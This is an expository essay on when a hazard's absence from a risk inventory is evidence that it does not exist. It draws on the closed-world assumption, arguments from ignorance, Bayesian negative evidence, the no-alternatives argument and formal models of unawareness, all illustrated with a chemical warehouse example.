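# Inferring That No Hazard Exists Because None Was Listed

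## What it means to infer safety from a list

A hazard is a possible source of serious harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it. People who assess risk for a living, such as plant engineers and insurers, mostly work from an inventory, a list of the hazards, threats or risk categories that an assessment considers. Suppose the safety officer at a warehouse for industrial chemicals has listed ten items: fire, spills, toxic vapour, contact between acids and bases, static discharge while staff pour solvents, corroded drums, forklift collisions, ventilation failure, flooding and theft. An insurer checks that the warehouse has a safeguard against every item and concludes that it is safe.

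That conclusion goes one step further than the checking did. Ten safeguards deal with ten hazards, and the warehouse is safe only if there is no eleventh that matters. The insurer's reason for believing so is that the list stops at ten. People move from "not on the list" to "not there" all the time, usually without noticing, and in many settings it does no harm. Whether it holds for the warehouse depends on why an entry is missing, and the reasons can differ a good deal:

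- The officer considered the hazard and ruled it out. She looked up earthquakes, found no seismic activity worth worrying about in the region, and left them off.
- She considered it and left it unresolved. Two of the solvents might give off a dangerous mixture in a very hot summer. Nobody on her team had data, the meeting ended, and the item never reached the list.
- She knew of it and placed it out of scope. A tanker could overturn on the access road, but she regards that as the haulier's business.
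- She never considered it. Some ethers form explosive peroxides as they age. A few old bottles stand at the back of the store, and nobody who works there has heard of the reaction.

The insurer cannot tell these cases apart, because each leaves the same blank. If the officer ruled a hazard out, its omission is only as reliable as her reasons, which the list does not contain. If she left the matter unresolved, a reader who takes the blank as a "no" is more confident than she was. She believes the tanker is a hazard, but whether anyone has dealt with it depends on the haulier, who may have left the access road for the warehouse to deal with. The ether bottles are a case of unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, rather than considering it and being unsure. Unawareness is unusual enough to need its own formal models. The officer would feel just as confident in her list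 whether or not the bottles were there, so the insurer cannot use her confidence to rule them out.

She could add an eleventh line reading "anything else". A catch-all like this makes a list formally exhaustive, but nobody can design a safeguard for it. Broad headings have a similar weakness. "Fire" is on the list and arguably covers whatever the ether bottles might do, but it isn't a threat model, which describes a path from a cause or actor to a harm. For example, a forklift punctures a drum, the solvent runs under a heater, and the vapour ignites. The warehouse's sprinklers protect against some paths to a fire but not others, so a hazard can be missing from an inventory even though its category is there.

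### The closed-world assumption

Database researchers had to state the insurer's inference exactly in the 1970s, because a program that answers questions needs a rule for questions its records don't cover. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the usual rule the closed-world assumption. Under this rule, the program treats as false anything it cannot derive from its records.

His example is a table of four teachers, three students and four facts about who teaches whom. Ask which teachers do not teach student B, and ordinary logic returns nobody. The table contains no negative facts, and the absence of an entry for teacher c and student B leaves that pairing unknown. Anyone reading the table would answer "c and d". A clerk could get the program to agree by entering the negative facts as well, but even in this toy case there are eight of them against four positive ones, and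 in a working database the negative facts would swamp the rest. Reiter's solution is to add them by rule. For a database DB, form the set

N = { not-P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }

for every relation P and every combination c of named individuals that P could apply to. The program then answers from DB and N together. Reiter was clear about the price. Leaving the negative facts implicit, he wrote, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". Someone who does not know whether teacher a teaches student C has no right to use the rule on that table.

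The presumption is reasonable for an airline. If Reiter finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, he rightly concludes that it does not fly that route. An airline creates a scheduled flight by putting it in the schedule, so the timetable is complete, misprints aside. But hazards in the warehouse arise independently of the safety officer's list, so the list can miss some, such as peroxides that form in the ether bottles.

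*Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975) draws the same distinction with different cases. The paper concerns SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography by conversation. If a catalogue of the rocks that astronauts brought back from the moon contains no basalt, "no" is the proper answer to a question about basalt. If a geography database contains no American volcanoes, the proper answer to a question about volcanoes is closer to "I don't know". The paper adds that knowledge of a subject can be complete in some parts and incomplete in others. A person may know every American state on the Pacific but very few of the country's rivers. *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources* (Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues) presents a formal language for describing sources that are complete for only part of their subject. Most hazard inventories are probably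 like this. If every delivery to a warehouse passes one gate and a clerk logs it, the list of substances on the premises may well be complete, but no similar procedure records every way those substances can hurt someone.

Collins and colleagues also say that whether a set is open or closed depends on how the person using it thinks of it, so two people may treat the same set differently. This matters when a document changes hands, because the officer may remember that her list was a first attempt, while the insurer receives only ten numbered lines and may assume they are complete.

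The closed-world rule fails when the records contain an unsettled alternative. Suppose the officer notes that the smell in bay 4 comes from a leak in drum A or drum B. The notes don't prove that drum A leaks, so under the rule it doesn't, and the same goes for drum B. Together, these conclusions contradict the notes. Reiter showed that this contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database made up entirely of Horn clauses, each of which makes at most one positive assertion and so cannot express "A or B". A hazard inventory with one item per line has the same form and also avoids the contradiction, but only because its author left out the alternative before anyone else read it, which is how the question about the two solvents disappeared.

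The closed-world rule lets us deny statements about the individuals that a database names, but it doesn't let us conclude that no others exist. That conclusion requires another premise, which Reiter (1981) listed separately in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* as the domain closure assumption. An insurer who concludes that nothing else in the building can explode must assume both that the notes are complete about every container they mention and that they mention every container.

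*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a related rule, under which a program may infer not-P once every possible proof of P has failed. Clark showed that the rule yields only conclusions that follow from a "completed" version of the database. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, in *Computational Intelligence*, give the simple example of a database that lists Mary, John and Ying as students. In the completed version, someone is a student if and only if that person is Mary, John or Ying. To conclude that Alan is not a student, the program must also establish that Alan is a different person from each of the three. Hazard lists fail this last condition more often than one might expect. "Static discharge while staff pour solvents" and "ignition during decanting" may be one hazard under two names, but a reader who searches for the second phrase will find nothing if the list uses only the first.

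Clark's rule is more appealing than a bare list because a person or program has searched for the hazard. But the search covers only the database, so even a complete search will miss any hazard that nobody entered.

### Arguments from ignorance

Philosophers call the insurer's reasoning an argument from ignorance, which concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. The argument can also run the other way, concluding that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it. Logic textbooks have long classed it as a fallacy. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, finds it acceptable in much everyday conversation, but he also discusses bad uses, including the Salem witchcraft trials.

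The usual test of an argument from ignorance is whether someone would have found out if the claim were true. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* calls this condition the epistemic closure principle and objects that some arguments from ignorance are cogent even where it need not hold. The presumption of innocence seems to be an example. A court acquits for lack of proof even when a guilty defendant could easily have left no trace, because it is following a rule about who has to prove what. A safety regulator could adopt a similar rule and license any warehouse whose listed hazards are under control, but it would know no more about the ether bottles than it did before.

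Engineers meet this argument in safety cases, which set out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system is safe to operate. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, includes "arguing from ignorance" among 33 fallacies and illustrates it with a hazard list. The example argument is that the engineers have identified all the credible hazards and that no evidence exists of any others. Greenwell and colleagues consider this fallacious because it cites no effort to find such evidence. An argument avoids the fallacy if it reports a sufficiently exhaustive search that found no counter-evidence. This distinction is sensible, but most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a search was exhaustive enough.

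One of the real safety cases in the study shows how hard it can be to judge an argument from ignorance. It claims that a store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, will be safe for at least the next ten million years. It supports this partly by stating that "No issues have been identified that have the potential to compromise safety". Two reviewers read the document independently, and both thought it the most convincing of the study's three cases. One of them marked a single passage as arguing from ignorance, but the two later agreed that its reasoning was not fallacious.

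Even so, Greenwell and colleagues found gaps that closely match the different kinds of blank in the warehouse list. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the document gave no examples of scenarios that experts had suggested and the panel had excluded, nor the panel's reasons. A reader therefore cannot tell which scenarios the panel ruled out and which it merely set aside. The analysis of human intrusion covered a period of ten million years but considered only present-day technology or moderate developments of it, so it left out inventions that nobody has thought of. Greenwell and colleagues admit they could hardly see how to avoid this limit of scope.

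### "If it were true, I would have heard"

Psychologists found the same inference by watching people answer questions. Collins and colleagues report a conversation about South America in which someone asks whether any place other than Venezuela has oil, and the respondent says, "Not particularly." In their reconstruction, he had no memory of oil in any other country on the continent, but he remembered that it was important for Venezuela and knew facts about each of the other countries that were less important than oil. He concluded that he would know if they had oil. The researchers call this a lack-of-knowledge inference.

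The program SCHOLAR used a version of this inference. Asked whether Guyana produces rubber, it compared how much its data contained about Guyana's crops with how prominently rubber figured in the entries for two rubber producers, Peru and Colombia. It answered "no" more confidently when it had more data on Guyana and when rubber was more important to the known producers. This is in effect induction in reverse. If several members of a class have a property, and we know at least as much about another member but haven't found the property there, that member probably lacks it.

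The man who answered about oil was wrong, because other South American countries were also making money from it, though less than Venezuela. This is a natural way for the inference to fail, since it works best for facts too large to miss.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked one man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he had not, because it was "not something that one would forget". Not remembering a handshake with an undersecretary would have been much weaker evidence. They then tested what strengthens this inference by asking fourteen students to rate how likely it was that a person had had some experience, such as whether a niece who had seen an oriole and a starling had also seen a robin. The scale ran from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly yes). The average rating across all scenarios was 1.26, and it fell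 to −0.78 when the students learned that the person had no memory of the experience. It fell to −1.46 if the scenario described the person as an expert on the subject, but only to −0.10 for a novice. Ratings also fell more for memorable experiences (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for forgettable ones (from 0.12 to −0.59).

A second experiment, with another fourteen students, tested how people judge expertise when nobody tells them who the expert is. Gentner and Collins expected that someone who recalled more similar things would seem better informed, so that failing to recall one more would count for more after five items than after two. Instead it counted for less, with ratings falling by 1.32 points after two items and 0.63 after five. One explanation they offer is that the larger number of items drew attention to how likely the experience was and away from what the person knew. The samples are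 small, and the ratings measure what students find convincing, which may not be correct. For the warehouse, the results still suggest asking whether the officer is an expert on ageing solvents and whether such an expert could easily overlook peroxides, since the number of items on her list doesn't answer either question.

*Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes the closed-world assumption as the belief that one would have found a proof if it existed, and connects inferences about absence with self-knowledge. The man with the handshake is consulting his own memory, so he has at least some idea of what he tends to remember. But the insurer is consulting someone else's list, and needs other evidence of what its author would have caught.

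The insurer doesn't know the detection power of the process behind the inventory, which is the probability that it would have listed a given hazard if the hazard existed. Detection power depends on both the process and the hazard, so a single inventory can have high detection power for one hazard and almost none for another. An officer who walks round the building will very likely notice a corroded drum, but could walk past the ether bottles every day for years. Given a figure for detection power, probability theory can show exactly how strongly a missing entry counts as evidence, but the figure has to come from facts about how people make lists. Whether a missing entry is evidence that the hazard is absent therefore depends on how the officer made her inventory, including whom she asked, which records she went through, what she left to others and when she stopped.

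## When a hazard's absence from a list is evidence that it does not exist

Suppose the insurer has heard that old bottles of ether can form explosive peroxides and, before opening the safety officer's inventory, puts the chance of this hazard in the warehouse at 20%. The inventory doesn't mention it. Either the hazard exists and the officer missed it, or there was nothing for her to list. Call the prior probability h and her detection power for this hazard d, and assume for now that she never lists a hazard that isn't there. A missed hazard then has probability h(1 − d), and no hazard has probability 1 − h. After reading the inventory, the insurer should believe that the hazard exists with probability

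P(hazard | not listed) = h(1 − d) / ( h(1 − d) + 1 − h )

If the officer would catch peroxides nine times out of ten, d is 0.9 and the probability falls from 20% to about 2.4% (0.02 divided by 0.82). If she would catch them three times out of ten, it falls only to about 15%. If she has never heard of the reaction, d is 0 and the probability stays at 20%, so the hazard's absence from her list is no evidence that it does not exist, however long the list is.

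The calculation is easier in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. A missing entry multiplies the odds by 1 − d, where d is the detection power, so when d is 0.9, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 40.

Even when each hazard is unlikely, the chance that a building has at least one can be worrying. For example, a building might have ten possible hazards, independent of each other, each with a prior of 20% and a detection power of 0.9. If the officer lists none of them, the probability of each drops to 2.4%, but the chance that at least one exists is still about 22%.

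Officers do sometimes list hazards that aren't there, often because they have copied an old form. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give a more general calculation, using the example of a drug that may be toxic. Their "sensitivity" is detection power under another name. Their "selectivity", l, is the probability that a test finds nothing when there is nothing to find. In the notation used here, their result is

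P(no hazard | not listed) = l(1 − h) / ( l(1 − h) + (1 − d)h )

When l is 1, this is the complement of the first formula. If the officer has a detection power of 0.9 but also lists one in five of the hazards that don't exist, l is 0.8 and a blank leaves the probability of peroxides at about 3% instead of 2.4%. Now suppose the form is copied and mentions peroxides with probability 0.3 whether or not the building contains any. A blank then leaves the insurer's probability of peroxides at 20%, although a detection power of 0.3 looked useful before. A blank is evidence that a hazard is absent only to the extent that the officer is more likely to leave the entry out when the hazard is absent than when it is present.

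If finding a hazard on a list would raise the probability that it exists, not finding it there must lower that probability at least slightly. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives a short proof. The reader's probability before checking the list is a weighted average of the two probabilities they could hold afterward, so it must lie between them.

### Absence of evidence

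Under these formulas, arguments from ignorance vary in strength, whereas logic textbooks treat them as unsound. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend the approach to other classic fallacies, whose strength also varies with their content. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" and "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" have the same form, but the second is much stronger if the drug has been through fifty good trials. In a Bayesian account, the strength of such an argument depends on what the listener already believed and on how much more likely the lack of evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false.

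The account also explains why a positive finding usually convinces people more than a negative one. Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and a test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a selectivity of 0.9. A positive result makes toxicity 87.5% likely, but a negative result makes safety only 75% likely. When the starting odds are even, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever selectivity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Hahn and colleagues think this is common in clinical and psychological tests.

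The ghost argument has another oddity, in that it moves from a lack of disproof to the existence of something. Hahn and colleagues show that even this can be reasonable. Someone asks whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If nobody has answered the invitation yet, the reply is worthless. If everybody has answered, Smith is coming. Between these extremes, confidence should grow with the number of replies, so the closed-world assumption can hold to a degree. (The experiments they ran on how people judge such arguments belong with the other experiments on reading incomplete lists.)

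In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober reached a similar position without using priors, by asking only whether the observation is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival. His main example is the missing fossil. Suppose two species share an ancestor, so intermediate forms once lived, but there is only a 1% chance that one of them left a fossil that somebody has found. The probability of finding no fossil is then 99%. If the species don't share an ancestor and no intermediate ever lived, it is 100%. The missing fossil is therefore evidence against common ancestry, but very weak evidence. So the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly wrong in this case, though it is about right as practical advice.

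Sober also discussed the physicist Arthur Eddington's story of someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and concludes from the catch that the lake contains no small fish. The net would have caught no small fish even if the lake had some. An officer who collects hazards from the warehouse's own accident reports has a similar problem, because the reports will omit any hazard that has not yet caused an accident there.

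### More than one assessor

Insurers who distrust a single list often commission more. If three assessors each have a detection power of 0.5 for peroxides and miss them independently, the probability that all three miss an existing peroxide hazard is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Three lists that omit peroxides then lower the probability of the hazard from 20% to about 3%. But if the assessors share all their blind spots, because they took the same course and use the same checklist, the probability stays at about 11% after the first list, however many of the other two also omit peroxides.

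Most real groups of assessors are presumably somewhere in between. Suppose nobody in the trade has learned to recognize one in five of the hazards the insurer worries about, and each assessor has an independent detection power of 0.625 for the rest. Each assessor still catches half of all hazards, so a study of any one of them would produce the same figure of 0.5. Three blanks now leave a probability of about 5.7% that the hazard exists, and adding more assessors from the same trade can't bring it below about 4.8%. With truly independent assessors, ten blanks would have reduced it to about 0.02%. The next assessor to add may therefore be more useful if chosen from a different trade, even if a better one is available from the same trade.

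Agreement among lists is a poor check on whether they are complete, because assessors who overlook the same hazards will also produce similar lists. An insurer who sees three nearly identical inventories may have three independent confirmations or the same omissions repeated three times. To find out which, the insurer has to ask how the assessors worked or compare their lists with hazards discovered in some other way.

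### The no-alternatives argument

The insurer might also argue that because competent people have looked hard for an eleventh hazard without finding one, there are probably few left to find. Physicists argue in a similar way for theories they cannot yet test, such as string theory. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) put this reasoning into probabilistic form in *The No Alternatives Argument*.

Let T be the claim that a theory H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have searched hard for an alternative to H and failed. H doesn't predict F, so F cannot support T in the ordinary way. Dawid and colleagues connect the two through Y, the number of suitable alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. If Y is small, the search is more likely to fail, and the theory that scientists did find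 is more likely to be right. A further variable, D, stands for the difficulty of the problem and for everything else that affects the search, such as the cleverness of the scientists. The argument makes five assumptions:

- Once we know Y, learning F tells us nothing more about T.
- D is independent of Y.
- More alternatives never make it more likely that the search fails, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
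- More alternatives never make T more likely.
- For at least two values of Y that we consider possible, the smaller number makes both F and T strictly more likely.

These assumptions imply that P(T | F) > P(T). In the proof, P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) is expressed as a sum over pairs of values of Y. For a pair i and k, and a given difficulty, the term is a positive multiple of (t_i − t_k)(f_i − f_k), where t_i and f_i are the probabilities of T and F given i alternatives. Neither t nor f rises as the number of alternatives increases, so the two factors never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The fifth assumption ensures that at least one term is positive. The result still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, provided that we aren't certain that there are.

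A made-up example shows how much the size of the effect can vary. Suppose there are either no alternatives or three, with equal probability. H is adequate with probability 90% if there are none and 30% if there are three, so the probability of T starts at 60%. If a search would overlook all three alternatives 40% of the time, its failure raises the probability of T to 73%. If it would overlook them 95% of the time, the probability rises only to 61%. Now suppose the scientists think their problem is equally likely to be the easier kind (40%) or the harder kind (95%). Failure then raises the probability of T from 60% to 66% and the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 58%, a larger proportional increase. As Dawid and colleagues point out, a failed search supports the theory, but it may give more support to the view that the problem is too difficult for present science.

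Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that proving some confirmation is of little use if the amount may be negligible. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger had conceded in a blog post that it may be, and that the amount depends heavily on context. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that a significant effect needs only priors that one could plausibly hold in a successful research field. The dispute is then about the field's track record rather than the theorem. As the original paper suggested, if similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly passed their tests, that is evidence that such problems have few solutions, and scientists can base their prior for Y on it. An insurer could similarly check how often accidents at comparable warehouses came from hazards that nobody had listed.

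van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, attacks the fourth assumption. He sees no reason why a theory's probability should depend on how many rivals it has, unless we treat theories like lottery tickets or already accept non-empirical evidence, which is what the argument was meant to establish. His counterexample has ten equally likely hypotheses, the first five of which imply a background claim. When the first hypothesis drops out, the background claim becomes less likely. He argues that a rational person may then lower the probability of the other four hypotheses that imply it to just under 10% each and raise the remaining five to about 12% each. This appears to count the same information twice, because the background claim lost probability only because the first hypothesis dropped out. Ordinary conditioning already accounts for that and leaves all nine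 survivors at about 11%. His broader complaint is stronger, since the effect of losing a rival can depend on which rival it was and not just on how many remain.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to hazard lists, because the number of unlisted hazards plainly bears on whether a warehouse is safe, whereas it is debatable whether the number of rivals bears on the truth of string theory. The second assumption, that difficulty is independent of number, is a bigger problem. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singled it out and proved a more general version of the theorem. In a complicated plant, hazards are likely to be both more numerous and harder to see, and this can reverse the inference. Suppose a plant is equally likely to be simple, with one hazard that a search has a 90% chance of catching, or complicated, with three hazards that the search has a 10% chance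 each of catching. If the search finds nothing, the plant is about 88% likely to be complicated, and the expected number of hazards rises from 2 to nearly 2.8.

A related argument starts from the absence of reasons. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) describe someone who leaves a fan on overnight because they see no good reason to think it is dangerous. They replace the number of alternatives with the number of good arguments for the danger, whether or not anyone has found them, and reverse one assumption, so that more such arguments make the danger more likely. Failing to find one then lowers the probability of danger. But the same person may also have found no good argument that the fan is safe, which by the same reasoning would lower the probability that it is safe. Eva and Hartmann accept that this objection severely restricts the argument. It works only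 where a person may properly consider the arguments on one side alone, which an insurer deciding on a warehouse can rarely do.

### The catch-all and unconceived alternatives

All of these calculations assign some probability to possibilities that nobody has described. Philosophers of science found this difficult to do with Bayes' theorem, which requires a complete set of hypotheses. In 1970, the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the usual way to complete the set, which is to add a catch-all hypothesis like the officer's "anything else". But to update the probabilities, we also need to know how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, and "anything else" makes no predictions.

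In the warehouse, staff in bay 4 complain of headaches. The officer gives a leaking drum a prior of 50%, faulty ventilation 30%, and "something else" 20%. She thinks that headaches would follow a leak with probability 0.3 and faulty ventilation with probability 0.1. If "something else" would never cause headaches, the leak is now 83% likely. If it would always cause them, the leak is 39% likely and "something else" is 53% likely. She has no principled way to choose between these figures. She can still say that a leak is five times as likely as faulty ventilation, because that ratio doesn't depend on "something else". So she knows which of the two to investigate first, but not whether the actual cause is on her list.

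The no-alternatives argument is in effect an attempt to limit the catch-all by reasoning about how many things it could contain. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued that history gives little confidence in such limits. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of without conceiving of others that the evidence of the time supported about as well and that later scientists accepted. Much of his evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin thought that children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies shed particles and pass them on. In Stanford's account, Darwin never seriously conceived that both generations might owe their traits to a common cause. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

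The older pessimistic induction is based on past theories that turned out to be false. Stanford's "new induction" is based on past failures to think of alternatives, so it is a claim about detection power. If capable people often failed to find alternatives that existed, a failed search is more probable even when alternatives exist, and the no-alternatives argument is weaker. Both sides use the history of science as evidence, but Dawid and colleagues look at how often theories in a given programme went on to predict correctly, while Stanford looks at how often theorists overlooked a serious rival. They can both be right about different fields.

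Some critics of Stanford reply that science now has far more people, better instruments and more varied methods, so Darwin's omissions are weak evidence about a modern research community. Stanford has answered that professional training and competition for grants may make modern scientists more conservative and so less likely to explore unusual theories. Anjan Chakravartty called the new induction a "red herring". In his view, a defender of science need only show that the successful parts of old theories survive in new ones, and if they do, it matters little whether anyone had conceived of the new ones in advance. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, disagrees and argues that unconceived alternatives help explain why science falls short when it does.

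Chakravartty's reply may be a good defence of physics, but it doesn't help the insurer. When a better theory replaces an old one, engineers can often keep using the old equations where they worked before. Likewise, all ten entries on the officer's list can remain correct after someone discovers the peroxides, but the bottles can still explode.

### Lists written by interested parties

Now suppose that the officer is honest but the warehouse's owner, who pays a higher premium for each entry, edits the officer's list before the insurer sees it. If the officer would catch peroxides with probability 0.9 and the owner would delete that entry half the time, the edited list's detection power is 0.45, and a blank lowers the probability of peroxides from 20% to only about 12%. The owner's deletions weaken the evidence, but they can't make a blank count as evidence that the hazard is present, because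 the list is always blank when the hazard is absent.

An owner's silence can make bad news more probable when the owner would have disclosed good news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this situation in 1981. In their models, a seller knows a product's quality and may disclose it or stay silent, but cannot lie, for instance because buyers can check any claim. Disclosure costs nothing, and buyers know that the seller has this information.

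Suppose there are ten warehouses, one at each safety score from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest and each owner knows their own score. If no owner discloses a score, the insurer treats every warehouse as average, at 5.5. Owners with a 6 or more then gain by disclosing theirs. The remaining five average 3, so the owners with a 4 or a 5 disclose too. The remaining three average 2, so the owner with a 3 discloses, and then the owner with a 2 does so for the same reason. Only the worst warehouse is left, so the insurer can treat silence as a score of 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

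It depends on what the insurer knows about the owner. Suppose that a reliable test for peroxides exists, that the owner has had it done with probability q whatever the state of the bottles, and that the owner shows the result only if it is clean. An owner whose bottles contain peroxides is always silent, while an owner whose bottles don't is silent only for want of a test. After silence, the probability of peroxides is

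h / ( h + (1 − h)(1 − q) )

With h at 20%, the probability of a hazard given the owner's silence is 100% if the owner has certainly run the test, 71% if q is 0.9, and 33% if q is 0.5. If nobody could have run the test, it stays at 20%. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that doubt about whether the owner has run the test can stop the unravelling, because owners with bad results can stay silent and pass for owners with no results.

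Everyday readers make the same inference from what a writer leaves out. Hahn and co-authors study how people can be "damned by faint praise", which happens when a weakly positive remark lowers a reader's opinion of them. A reader told only that James is punctual and polite may suspect that he has no better qualities, since a friendly referee would have mentioned them. An ordinary Bayesian model cannot produce this drop from positive information, so the researchers add a term for epistemic closure, the degree to which the reader can take the account as complete.

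The reader of a reference knows roughly what referees usually praise. An insurer needs similar knowledge of what a warehouse owner could have shown, but readers of hazard lists often lack it. An insurer who has never heard of the peroxide test won't notice that the certificate is missing, so an owner with a bad result loses nothing by keeping quiet. A questionnaire can help, because the insurer will notice if the owner leaves "Have you tested your ethers for peroxides?" blank. But someone has to know enough to write the question. If neither the owner nor the insurer has heard of peroxides, the owner isn't withholding anything, and the insurer can learn nothing from the silence.

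## Formal models of people who are unaware of something

A safety officer who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that her ether bottles contain peroxides also thinks there is a 999 in a thousand chance that they don't. Because she has considered the question, she could order a test, or change her opinion after reading about an accident elsewhere. An officer who has never heard that ether can form peroxides has no proposition to assign a probability to. Giving her a probability of zero would be wrong, because that would make her certain that there are no peroxides, and she has no view on that either.

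In *Awareness*, a survey of the formal models, Schipper (2014) treats unawareness as all or nothing. The survey also treats it as symmetric, meaning that anyone who can think that a mould has antibiotic properties can also think that it has none.

In everyday English, being unaware of something can simply mean not knowing it. As Board and Chung point out in *Object-Based Unawareness* (2007), "I was not aware that you were in town" means only that the speaker didn't know. One way to tell the two conditions apart is to ask. If the officer merely doesn't know whether her bottles contain peroxides, she can say so, but if she was unaware of the possibility, the question makes her aware of it. Asking her for a probability would do the same, so the insurer can't measure her unawareness that way.

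### Why an ordinary model has no room for unawareness

Economists wanted to separate the effects of unawareness from those of careless thinking, so they sought to model people who reason perfectly about everything they can conceive. Their usual model of knowledge starts from a set W of states, each a way things might be. An event is a set of states, so "the bottles contain peroxides" is the set of states in which they do. ¬E is the set of states outside E, and K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows E. In the standard version, she knows E if it holds in every state she considers possible.

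At first this model seems able to represent unawareness. Suppose that in one state the bottles contain peroxides, and the officer sees a crust round the caps and knows that they do. In the other state the bottles are clean, she notices nothing, and she considers both states possible. (A more careful officer would realise that she would have noticed a crust if there were peroxides.) When the bottles are clean, she doesn't know that they contain peroxides. She also doesn't know that she doesn't know, because she can't rule out the state in which she does know. One might define being unaware of something as not knowing it and not knowing that one doesn't know it.

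In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that neither this definition nor any other sensible one will work. Write U(E) for the states in which the person is unaware of E. They proposed three conditions:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). Someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
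- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They also assumed Necessitation, K(W) = W, which means that a person always knows whatever is true in every state. From these four assumptions it follows that U(E) is empty for every event E, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. The proof takes one line:

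U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(¬∅) = ¬K(W) = ∅

Suppose the officer is unaware of peroxides. By AU introspection, she is unaware of her own unawareness, so by Plausibility she doesn't know that she doesn't know about that unawareness. By KU introspection, she doesn't know about it in any state. "I don't know that I am unaware of peroxides" is therefore true in every state, and by Necessitation she knows whatever is true in every state, which contradicts the Plausibility step. The same contradiction arises for the officer who missed the crust. Her double ignorance satisfies Plausibility and KU introspection, but she knows too much about that ignorance to satisfy AU introspection.

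Dropping Necessitation doesn't help much if we keep Monotonicity, the assumption that someone who knows E also knows anything that E implies. The first steps of the proof still show that a person who is unaware of something doesn't know W. Every event implies W, so by Monotonicity she would know W if she knew any event. She therefore knows nothing. An officer who had overlooked the peroxides would then not even know that her drums were corroded.

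The proof works for any definition of K that satisfies the assumptions. Schipper notes that Necessitation holds for every notion of knowledge or belief in the literature, including "believes with probability at least p". The theorem therefore still holds when probabilities replace knowledge, and a low probability can't represent unawareness.

Necessitation implies that people know every tautology, including "either the ether bottles contain peroxides or they do not." But an officer who has never heard of peroxides doesn't know this in any useful sense.

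### Models that limit what a person can think about

The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern had already found one solution in 1988. They attached to each state a list of the sentences the person is aware of. She knows a sentence implicitly if it is true in every state she considers possible, and explicitly if it is also on her list. This gives up the assumption that a person who is aware of one sentence is aware of every other sentence that is true in exactly the same states, which Dekel and colleagues call event-sufficiency. For example, "drum A is corroded" is true in the same states as "drum A is corroded, and the ether bottles either contain peroxides or do not", but the officer can have the shorter sentence on her list without the longer one.

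Most later work adds the restriction that a person is aware of a sentence if and only if she is aware of every basic proposition in it. Schipper admits that this is not harmless, since people sometimes fail to connect their thoughts. It is a serious limit for hazard lists, because an officer may know about the forklift, the solvent and the heater without ever imagining the fire they could cause together. Under the restriction, she counts as aware of that fire. Fagin and Halpern's lists can represent her omission, but only without the restriction.

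Schipper also finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret when the person can't conceive of what she supposedly knows. He compares it to Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. He also points out that these models describe a person's mind from outside. She couldn't use one herself, because seeing it would make her aware of what she had missed.

The economists Modica and Rustichini began by defining a person as aware of something if she either knows it or knows that she doesn't know it. Economists usually assume that people always know what they don't know, which, under this definition, makes everyone aware of everything. Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model therefore applies that assumption only to things the person is aware of. It has full states for the analyst and poorer, subjective states that describe only what the person can conceive. If the officer's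 subjective states don't describe peroxides, neither "the bottles contain peroxides" nor its denial is true in them. But the model works for only one person. If we added the insurer, the officer would have to suppose that he was aware of everything she was aware of.

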